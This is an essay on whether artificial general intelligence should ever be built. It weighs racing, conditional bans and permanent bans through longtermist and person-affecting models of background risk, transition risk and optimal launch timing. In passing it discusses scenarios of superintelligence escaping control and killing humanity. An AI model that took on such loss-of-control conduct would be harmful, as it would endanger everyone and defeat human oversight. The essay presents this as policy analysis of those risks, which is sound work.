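# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Should Ever Be Built: Longtermists, Transhumanists and Advocates of a Permanent Ban

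## The question and the main answers to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and many of the people who work on it or study its risks think it could lead to human extinction. Some of them want AGI built soon, with as much care as competition allows. Others want governments to forbid it until someone can show that it is safe, and a third group wants it never to be built, however good the safety research becomes.

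Definitions of AGI vary, and under some of them it may already exist. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he is right, the question of whether to build AGI is already partly settled. Most of the argument, though, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in virtually every domain. AGI matters to that argument largely as the step before superintelligence, because a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work can also do AI research, and might then design its own successors faster than people could check them.

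Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want it to pursue. Researchers have no method that demonstrably works on a superintelligence. If they did, those who want to build now and those who want to wait would have little left to disagree about. Both groups fear an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an event that kills humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The second half of that definition matters here because, on some views, a humanity that lives on safely but never develops further has also lost most of its potential.

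Two outlooks shape the debate, and people often confuse them. Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, disease and current levels of intelligence. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom traces transhumanism to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment and finds an early hint of it in Condorcet's speculation that medicine might extend human life without any fixed limit.

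Longtermism and transhumanism do not imply each other. Longtermism is a claim about how much the far future matters, and it does not specify what that future should contain. A longtermist could hope for a million years of ordinary, unmodified people living well on Earth, while a transhumanist could care only about getting people now alive past ninety in good health.

People can want human enhancement without wanting superintelligence, since extinction would also end longevity research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known campaigner for a halt to AI, came out of the transhumanist movement. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him, said in *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, that he was a techno-optimist in his youth and still is. Soares wants an international ban on superintelligence, the "it" in the book's title.

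### Three answers

Most people building AGI think they should build it soon and carefully. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has publicly put the chance of AI going "really badly" at 25%, as The Last Invention notes, and Anthropic continues to develop stronger models. The usual defence is that somebody will build superintelligence regardless, so it should be somebody cautious. Amodei was also among the technology leaders pressing for more government oversight in September 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

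Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, wants a conditional ban, which would end once developers meet stated conditions such as proof of safety. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the statement's signatories ask for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably.

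Supporters of a permanent ban want it to stay in force whatever safety research achieves. The protest group Stop AI argues in its written proposal that nobody should build AGI without proof that it will stay safe forever. Since no experiment could provide that proof, the group concludes that nobody should ever build it. It also wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That would include all of today's leading systems.

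### Tegmark's two camps

*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) classifies the positions differently, dividing the AI safety community into two camps. It was posted in October 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where much of that community argues. Camp A is "Race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B is "Don't race to superintelligence". People in Camp A typically say that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or the absence of regulation, and that their own company or country should therefore get there first. People in Camp B say that racing leads to loss of control, tyranny or extinction.

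Tegmark supported the division by comparing the signatories of two open letters. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and so did many of their critics. Tegmark then invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. He admitted that signatures were an imperfect guide, because an employee of one top company had told him he would have signed if he had not feared for his career. Tegmark also thought that Camp A tended to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tended to favour binding safety standards like those drug makers must meet before selling a medicine.

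Several readers objected to Tegmark's division into two camps. One commented on his post that it left no place for people who wanted both global coordination and safety research in case coordination fails. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), a reply on the same forum, recasts the camps as compatible plans, one to stop the race by international agreement and the other to try meanwhile to make superintelligence go well in case the race continues. But the plan to stop the race, as the reply describes it, ends with humanity building aligned superintelligence later, which leaves out the option of never building it.

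A commenter who posts as Raemon had already pointed out this gap under the original post, writing that if Tegmark's complaint was that the public lacks nuance, he should have separated "never build" superintelligence from "don't build" it until that can be done safely. Another participant agreed that Camp B contains both positions, labelled them B1 and B2, and argued that the difference could wait because both would recommend the same things for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan.

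The disagreement that followed turns on what people would choose if they could not have their favourite outcome. Two people may both think it best to wait until superintelligence is safe, and still rank the alternatives differently:

- wait until it is safe; failing that, build it now and try to be careful; failing that, never build it
- wait until it is safe; failing that, never build it; failing that, build it now and try to be careful

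Some people may consider a permanent ban worse than the race to build AGI. One commenter thought such people do exist, and that they would refuse to back measures that sharply cut the chance of superintelligence ever existing. Others wanted to set the matter aside because they knew of no concrete recommendation on which "never" and "not until safe" differed. They also noted that laws can be repealed, and thought it misguided to argue over whether to stop for good or pause for five or twenty years while extinction was the nearer danger.

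The point about repeal is reasonable, though it doesn't reassure someone who fears that a ban would outlast its purpose. Stop AI's proposal weakens the claim that the two groups recommend the same things. It calls for a US federal agency to police AI, and its most important requirement for the agency's members is that they believe the control problem is impossible to solve. Officials chosen for that belief would be very unlikely to certify that someone had solved it. A supporter of a conditional ban would have to oppose this requirement, because the condition for lifting the ban would then exist in name only.

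### Extropians, Cosmists and Terrans

Builders and abolitionists both trace back to the Extropians, a small movement of the 1980s and 1990s. Its name comes from "extropy", a word the group coined for the opposite of entropy, the tendency toward disorder. Max More, a co-founder, described extropy to The Last Invention as the increase of intelligence, usable energy and vitality. On an early internet mailing list, the Extropians discussed colonies on Mars, life extension, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. Max More has been signed up to be frozen since 1986. The group also discussed superintelligence, which they expected to cure death and solve most other problems, and More hoped that people would merge with it. The list's members included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind.

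Even these enthusiasts had not settled who would be left to enjoy the result. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel, himself an AI researcher, found it hard to reconcile More's promise of a benevolent superhuman with the calm about the destruction of the human race shown by Hans Moravec, a roboticist the movement also admired. Goertzel considered this contradiction both Extropianism's core weakness and a main source of its energy.

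Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager and was at first more eager than anyone. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls noticing in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, that a technology could wipe out intelligent life on Earth. He still meant to pursue AI as fast as possible, but his reason was now to get there before nanotechnology did. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has since said that its founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality (MIRI, 2024).

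Yudkowsky gave up that assumption in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at his 1997 AI designs and concluding that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have killed everyone. He writes that he had good arguments for taking the risk, but that it could have killed him anyway. He adopted a conditional rule, not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. Around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, still hoping that superintelligence would come. MIRI continues to expect unprecedented prosperity if humanity gets through the transition.

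The comments under that essay contain almost all of the argument between racing and waiting. Legg objected that solving safety would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who did the safety work first was unlikely to win the race. Another reader replied that getting there sooner has no value unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Camp A still relies on Legg's argument, and Camp B on the reply.

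Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who built artificial neural networks in Japan and later in China, was outside this circle. As early as 1989, when he wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), he imagined that governments had banned "artilects", his word for artificial intellects far beyond the human level, and asked whether the ban should last forever. He saw a case that humanity had a duty to begin the next phase of evolution, and that refusing would be a crime on a cosmic scale. He called those who would let artilects evolve freely "Cosmists", and their opponents "Terras", later "Terrans". By August 1997 the Extropians were debating his Cosmists and Terrans on their mailing list.

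De Garis's 2008 paper *The Artilect War* predicted that the two sides would fight. He expected the Terrans to accept killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. They would have to strike before the machines grew too strong, and the Cosmists, anticipating this, would arm themselves in advance. He added a third party, the "Cyborgs", who would turn themselves into artilects piece by piece, and whom the Terrans would treat as Cosmists. He forecast billions of deaths by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which is weak evidence. He also cited shows of hands at his lectures, where audiences split somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40 on whether humanity should build artilects despite the danger.

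De Garis was of two minds then, and still was in a 2026 interview, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026). His scheme has no party that wants to wait until artilects are safe. He thought it naive to expect obedience from a machine that rewrites itself, and if he was right, the wait would never end. A conditional ban therefore differs from a permanent one only for people who don't rule out solving alignment.

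### Why the split stayed hidden

For most of the 2020s, nobody had to choose between "never" and "not until safe". Supporters of both positions thought superintelligence was not yet safe to build, so they wanted it stopped, and they could demand a pause without saying how it would end. A commenter under Tegmark's post observed that ControlAI, PauseAI and Stop AI differ about what should happen after a moratorium, and argued that those differences are moot until there is one. Another wrote that, from PauseAI's side, it and Stop AI were for now "on exactly the same team". One participant in the discussion had never come across a defender of "never" and asked to read one.

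In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and separately pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to ask for an outright ban. The bill covers more than its title suggests, because the sponsors' summary, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), counts as superintelligence any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI.

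Some of the bill's backers seem to want less than it provides. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed it in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that a ban would be a good thing "for the foreseeable future". Anyone who would rather see superintelligence built in a hurry than never built has reason to support the bill's pause and vote against its ban.

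## The longtermist case that never building AGI would be a catastrophe

People who would take a hurried superintelligence over none at all often reason as longtermists, roughly like this:

1. The future could hold vast numbers of good lives, and it matters a great deal whether those lives ever happen.
2. Nearly all of them depend on technology far beyond today's, above all the ability to settle other star systems.
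3. Humanity needs AGI, either to develop that technology or to survive long enough to develop it.
4. Never building AGI would therefore forfeit nearly all the value that the future could have had.

*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes much the same argument, with illustrative numbers. It assigns zero value to a future in which misaligned AI kills everyone this century, and perhaps a billionth of the possible value to one in which humanity renounces advanced AI and lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as people live now, until an asteroid or a supervolcano kills everyone. Both values are negligible next to that of a future that achieves half of what was possible, so the essay concludes that never developing advanced AI would be a loss on the same scale as extinction.

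Bostrom similarly told UnHerd in late 2023 that "it would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence", because he thinks all paths to really great futures lead through superintelligence. He had begun to worry that alarm could lead to a permanent ban, though he thought this unlikely and still wanted people to be somewhat more concerned about AI than they were. MIRI, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence now, has also said that never building it would be tragic.

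### Why a longtermist can wait but cannot accept "never"

The best-known estimates of the size of the future come from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), a short philosophy paper on how many lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that machinery around each star could perform 10⁴² computations a second, and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. Those figures allow 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once, so a century's delay would lose about 10³⁸ lives, or some 10²⁹ for every second. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind could be a person, he also counted only biological humans, at ten billion per star, and still got a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

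Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians should focus on minimising existential risk, not on speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can delay space settlement by only years or decades. If the settled future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of it. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years in exchange for that one point. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years".

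The same arithmetic gives a longtermist reason to be extremely patient about AGI. Waiting a thousand years would lose a millionth of a billion-year future, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than one in a million. A ban that nobody ever lifts would lose the entire billion years. The phrase "astronomical waste" tends to obscure this difference between delay and permanent loss. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that writers often use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand, whereas Bostrom coined it for the loss from expanding late.

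All of this assumes an impersonal view of ethics, which also counts good lives that could be brought into existence. It also assumes that welfare adds up across people and that a life counts about the same whenever it is lived. Bostrom thought the last two assumptions could be loosened a good deal without changing the result.

### Stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. He defined them in terms of technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation's productive power and control over nature are close to the maximum it could feasibly achieve.

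- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably bad.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Stagnation can happen in several ways. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, or collapse and recover endlessly. It might also level off, perhaps somewhat above where it is now but far short of maturity. If humanity needs AGI to reach maturity, an effective permanent ban would lead to levelling off. Nobody in such a world would have to die early, and people could live better than anyone does today.

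Bostrom told UnHerd that a disaster has to last indefinitely to count as existential, so a collapse followed centuries later by a new civilisation might not qualify. By that standard, a ban on AGI that lapses after 500 years isn't an existential catastrophe either. A longtermist has to worry about the chance that a ban never ends. If that chance is 5%, the ban is still worth having so long as it cuts the risk of losing the future in other ways by five percentage points. Someone who puts the danger from AGI at 25%, and thinks more time would remove most of it, should support a ban even at some risk that it becomes permanent.

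### Background risk and transition risk

Bostrom implicitly assumes that nothing kills humanity during his ten million years of acceptable delay. Background risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe from everything other than advanced AI, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Transition risk is the one-off chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls these "state" and "step" risks and describes the trade-off between them. Delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, which lowers the transition risk, but the background risk accumulates as they work.

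To illustrate the trade with invented numbers, suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Suppose also that humanity could build superintelligence today with a transition risk of 10%, and that success would cut the yearly risk to 0.001%.

| Years from now | Chance of survival, never building | Chance of survival, building today |
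|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 89.9% |
| 200 | 81.9% | 89.8% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 89.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 81.4% |

The two options break even after about 106 years, so these numbers favour building only for someone who looks well beyond the next century. The case for building is stronger if the aim is to maximise the expected length of the future. Humanity would last another 1,000 years on average without superintelligence and 90,000 years with it, so never building would be better only if the transition risk were above 99%. Someone with this aim can therefore think that AGI is very likely to kill everyone and still consider never building it the worst option.

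AGI could, however, be delayed rather than built now or never. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. A longtermist who believes that figure should therefore accept a delay of about ten years to remove one percentage point of transition risk. *Astronomical Waste* would justify a delay a million times longer. Waiting 20 years to cut the transition risk from 10% to 5% would be well worth it, raising the overall chance of success from 90% to 93%. If the same improvement took 50 years, the overall chance would barely increase.

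Simple calculus gives the best time to launch. If *r* is the yearly background risk and *q* is the transition risk of a system launched in year *t*, the chance of getting through both is about e^(−*rt*) × (1 − *q*). Waiting another year improves that chance as long as the year's fall in *q*, divided by 1 − *q*, is greater than *r*. If *q* starts at 10% and declines at a rate of 10% a year, with *r* at 0.1%, humanity should wait about 23 years and launch when *q* has reached 1%. If *q* declines at only 1% a year, humanity should launch after about ten years, with the risk still at 9%. Slow progress in safety research is therefore a reason to accept more danger, a conclusion many people will find hard to accept.

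A government that fears for its own survival will also launch AGI earlier than is best for humanity. If it believes it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, and safety improves at the faster rate, it serves its own interests by launching once the transition risk falls to about 9%, though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk falls to 1%.

In this model, never launching is the best policy only in special cases. If the background risk stays above some fixed level, however small, humanity eventually dies out, so any real chance of a successful transition is better. A permanent ban can be the best policy if every possible superintelligence would be fatal, or if people can push the background risk down towards zero without superintelligence.

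The level of background risk matters enormously, and nobody knows what it is. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used the 0.1% figure to discount the future. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates imply a similar figure. He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, with about one in ten coming from AI, which leaves roughly 0.07% a year for everything else. These are educated guesses about dangers that people create.

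Natural dangers are much smaller. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals, that natural existential risk is below one in 870,000 a year. If humanity could control the dangers it creates without AGI, leaving only the natural risk, it would take more than 90,000 years for the risk avoided by building AGI to outweigh a 10% transition risk, even if superintelligence then eliminated every other danger.

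### Growth as another way out

Economists have asked whether the background risk might fall by itself as the world gets richer. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a draft from a summer fellowship at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk first rises and then falls with growth. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution, which tends to get worse as poor countries industrialise and better once they can afford to clean up.

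Trammell and Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the theory around the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe in each period. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough that its sum over all future time is finite. If technology and the precautions people take both stay at today's level, the hazard rate stays constant and the sum grows without limit. In this model, permanent stagnation therefore makes eventual extinction certain.

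They explain why risk might fall by imagining a planner who divides what an economy can produce between consumption and safety. The hazard rate is proportional to *A*ᵅ*x*ᵝ, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share consumed. Better technology raises the danger, but because β is greater than α, a society that keeps its consumption fixed and puts all its additional output into safety can more than offset the increase. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk climbs. Once they are rich, extra consumption adds little and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more and more on safety.

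Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, measured by the parameter γ. Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1. With γ at 1.5 and a hazard rate of 0.1% today, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving for good in the model. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, mainly because humanity skips ten dangerous years.

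The same paper also contains a reason not to build AGI quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when the danger comes from developing new technologies, rather than from their continued existence, complete stagnation "is always the safest path of all". Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist, whereas the transition to superintelligence is dangerous mostly while it is happening. A world that has nuclear weapons and hasn't built superintelligence faces both kinds of risk, and the safest growth rate in the model depends on which is larger. In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) put more weight on the dangers that already exist, and conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high.

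A participant in the discussion of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that if humanity is at the foot of a "risk mountain" with a high enough peak, staying there may be better than climbing over. If the climb would almost certainly kill everyone, whatever lies on the far side would not justify it.

The fall in risk also depends on someone noticing the danger and paying to reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the planner sets policy optimally, and they acknowledge work arguing that real policy is far from optimal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that AI systems in charge may underestimate the danger if their values became fixed before anyone realised that growth was raising the risk of extinction. They may then never take the precautions that a richer human society would have taken.

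Banning AGI isn't the same as stopping growth. The model in which stagnation is fatal concerns technology as a whole, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing particular dangerous technologies while supporting protective ones may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that this distinction will gradually disappear. AI that can replace human labour might make economies grow at least ten times faster, and nearly all innovation would then come from AI, so stopping AI would be like deciding in 1880 to pause electricity.

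That comparison exaggerates what a country loses by refusing AGI in advance. The country would give up the extra growth but keep whatever growth it had before. At 2% a year, output would be about 20,000 times larger after 500 years. Perhaps growth can't continue that long without AGI, but somebody has to show that, and the possibility of faster growth with AGI isn't evidence for it. The electricity argument is much stronger against a ban imposed after the economy already depends on the technology.

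### Whether AGI would make everything else safer

Bostrom wants AGI to come before certain other inventions mainly because it could protect people from them. In the UnHerd interview, he said that if advanced synthetic biology comes first, then molecular nanotechnology and then superintelligence, humanity has to survive three dangers. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, he expects it to deal with the other two. Assuming, for illustration, a 10% risk from each, the chance of catastrophe is 27% in the first case and 10% in the second. Bostrom added that the real problem is more complicated, because people need time to prepare for AI. He also thought civilisation was unlikely to stay on track through a thousand years of waiting.

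The blogger Scott Alexander is even more pessimistic about a world without AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, quotes him as expecting such a future to be "short and grim", most likely because people kill themselves with synthetic biology, and otherwise because of stagnation, totalitarianism and falling birth rates. The forecast isn't based on a model, but it explains how someone can fear AGI and still want it.

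The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how much such protection would have to achieve for the longtermist case to succeed. In the simplest model in his paper *High risk, low reward*, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four times as much as one century, and if it is 0.1%, nearly a thousand times as much. So people who think the world is very dangerous can't also say that the future is astronomically valuable, unless they believe that the danger will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and finds it poorly supported.

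He is writing about the value of reducing existential risk today, but his point applies equally to the value of building AGI. Someone who says that a permanent ban would forfeit an astronomically large future has to assume that AGI would cause the drop in risk and then keep the risk low. For humanity to last a billion years on average, the yearly risk would have to be about one in a billion, and the 0.001% in the example above is ten thousand times that.

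Rethink Priorities examined the argument that the world is in a time of perils which aligned AI will end, and found 18 premises that the argument might need. It also describes alternatives, including a future in which AI makes people richer without making them much safer, and one in which AI speeds up bioengineering faster than anyone can manage the consequences. The organisation thinks it reasonable to give the full time-of-perils story a low probability, but notes that the stakes are so high that even a 10% chance of its being true could dominate an expected value calculation. People disagree about how far to follow such calculations when the probabilities get very small.

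Alignment also does not guarantee safety. An AI that does what its makers want will help a government build weapons if the government wants them. Several rival powers, each with an obedient superintelligence, could be in more danger than they are today. For AGI to lower the background risk permanently, its owners would have to agree on some way of restraining each other, or one of them would have to become strong enough to restrain the rest.

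### Whether humanity could do without it

The forum essay gives two reasons to think that a great future requires AI. The first is that AI could quickly finish scientific projects that might otherwise take millennia. The second is that some tasks, such as managing self-replicating probes or transforming other planets, seem to need machines that act on their own.

Speed is a weak reason for a longtermist to want AGI. If people without AGI needed 10,000 years to learn how to settle other stars, the delay would take up only a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future. Whether they would survive those 10,000 years matters more, and that again depends on the background risk. At 0.1% a year, they would have about one chance in 22,000. If only natural dangers remained, they would have a 99% chance. The argument that AGI is *necessary* therefore rests mostly on how dangerous people are to each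 other without it.

Autonomous probes are a better example, though they don't obviously require AGI. A probe has to mine, navigate, and repair and copy itself far from anyone who could help, but it doesn't have to do AI research or persuade voters. The essay claims only that without AI, the chance of a flourishing long-term future drops so far that such a future is practically out of reach. This is weaker than claiming that AI is necessary, and the essay doesn't estimate how far the chance drops.

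Settling other stars might also prove impossible with or without AGI. Humanity would then lose far less from a permanent ban, because the 10³⁸ lives would never have been possible. It would lose only what AGI could have done for people on and around Earth. That loss could still be very large, but it wouldn't be a billion times larger than the future humanity has without AGI.

### Whether stagnation deserves the name

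In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to defining existential risk by lost potential at all. They argue that the definition rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. If humanity chose to remain as it is, this definition would count that as the same kind of disaster as extinction in a nuclear war.

The forum essay's example shows how odd this can sound. With ten billion people alive at any time and lives of 80 years, another 100,000 years on Earth would contain more than 12 trillion people, about a hundred times as many as have ever lived. It would be the longest and most populous civilisation in human history. The essay assigns that future a billionth of the possible value because it divides by the number of people who could have lived among the stars.

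A longtermist can reply that the loss is the same size whether or not one calls it a catastrophe. This is true if good lives add up without limit, but not for anyone who thinks that each additional life adds less than the one before, or that people have strong reasons not to kill and only weak reasons to create new lives. Extinction would kill eight billion people against their will, while stagnation would kill nobody. The impersonal view can also imply that extinction isn't the worst case. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* points out that the AI systems that killed humanity might go on to settle the galaxies, so anyone who would value their civilisation should consider stagnation the greater loss.

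Even a longtermist who agrees that stagnation without AGI would be a catastrophe has grounds for judging it less severely than extinction, because a surviving society can still decide to build AGI. Each generation that keeps the ban leaves that decision open to the next, unless the ban comes with a regime that nobody can overthrow.

### Whether a larger future would be a better one

The argument so far assumes that the additional lives would be good. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, because most people think that present human lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the stars could presumably arrange tolerable conditions for its members. Proponents of suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness, reject this reasoning. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik argues that space colonisation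 is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, since it could multiply the animals and digital minds that suffer.

People who don't share that ethical outlook have similar worries. Rethink Priorities lists a future in which humanity aligns its AI but still fails to end the suffering of farmed and wild animals, so the future is bad on balance. Bostrom told UnHerd that he didn't want a future in which most minds are digital and "horribly oppressed". He observed that people already find it hard to feel for animals, which at least have faces and can squeak.

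Suppose that one life in every hundred is miserable. Expansion is good on balance only if 99 good lives can make up for the miserable one. Many people would say they can if the misery were mild, but not if it were decades of torture. The number of stars doesn't affect the answer, because more stars would increase the good and the miserable lives in the same proportion. If the average value of a life is negative, then 10³⁸ lives would be a worse disaster than any earthbound civilisation could produce, and permanent stagnation would be one of the better outcomes.

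The usual reply is that a civilisation with advanced technology could also get rid of suffering. It could replace meat, cure painful diseases and perhaps one day help wild animals, whereas a world that stays as it is would still have slaughterhouses. Although such a civilisation could do these things, it might not choose to. Factory farming grew up among people who were richer and better informed than their ancestors. However, a ban that held back only cautious developers would be a practical problem for suffering-focused opponents of AGI, because it would leave superintelligence to people who care less about suffering. The expansion might then go ahead and cause more of it.

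## The case from the lives of people alive today

A longtermist can accept waiting centuries for AGI, but everyone alive today would be dead before it arrived. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and superintelligence might make most of those deaths preventable. Someone who cares mainly about people now living therefore has reason to want it within their lifetimes, even at considerable risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how much risk would be worth taking for their sake.

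He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill the patient the same day. Without it, the risk on any one day is small, but it adds up until the patient dies. He thinks this comparison fits better than the one some critics of AI development make with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas people who forgo superintelligence will still die within decades. In an interview with Wired, quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, he said "if nobody builds it, everyone dies!", reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

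The working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. In practice, its models count only people alive now. When readers objected to this in the online discussion, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the view as the whole truth, but thought it might be one component of a more plausible ethics and so worth working out separately. The paper also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, simulations and the moral status of digital minds.

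Delay is much harder to justify if only people alive today count. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is just under 0.8% of a population of eight billion. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million deaths. So when the risk is already fairly low, reducing it by one more percentage point justifies a delay of little more than a year. A longtermist would wait ten years or far longer for the same reduction.

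### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. The average person has about 40 years left, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the mortality rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

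If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general rule also allows life after the launch to be better or worse than life now:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

- *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, here 1/40 or 2.5%.
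- *m*₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- *q*₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
- *q*₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

Someone with a constant yearly risk of death *m* can expect to live 1/*m* years. The rule therefore compares the quality-adjusted life people have now, *q*₀/*m*₀, with their chance of getting *q*₁/*m*₁ instead.

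The 97% threshold depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

A rise in life expectancy doesn't make a gamble acceptable, and Bostrom told a reader that he hadn't meant to suggest it did. Launching with a 96% chance that everybody dies at once would still raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, because the other 4% is a chance of an extremely long life.

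### How long to wait

A heart patient may also put off the operation until a better surgeon is available. The simplest model of when to launch ignores the years people live before the launch, which are few compared with 1,400, and maximises each person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. The calculation is the same as for the longtermist trade-off, with a person's yearly chance of dying, *m*, in place of the background risk. If the risk of catastrophe has reached *p* and is falling at a yearly rate *r*, waiting slightly longer lowers the chance of survival at a rate of *m*(1 − *p*), because some people die who would have survived the launch, and raises it at a rate of *rp*, because the launch becomes safer. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal, at *p* = *m*/(*m* + *r*). With *m* at 2.5% and *r* at 10%, that is when the risk has fallen to 20%, which takes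 about nine years from a starting risk of 50%.

Bostrom's Appendix A also counts the years before the launch. Expected remaining life is then

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁,

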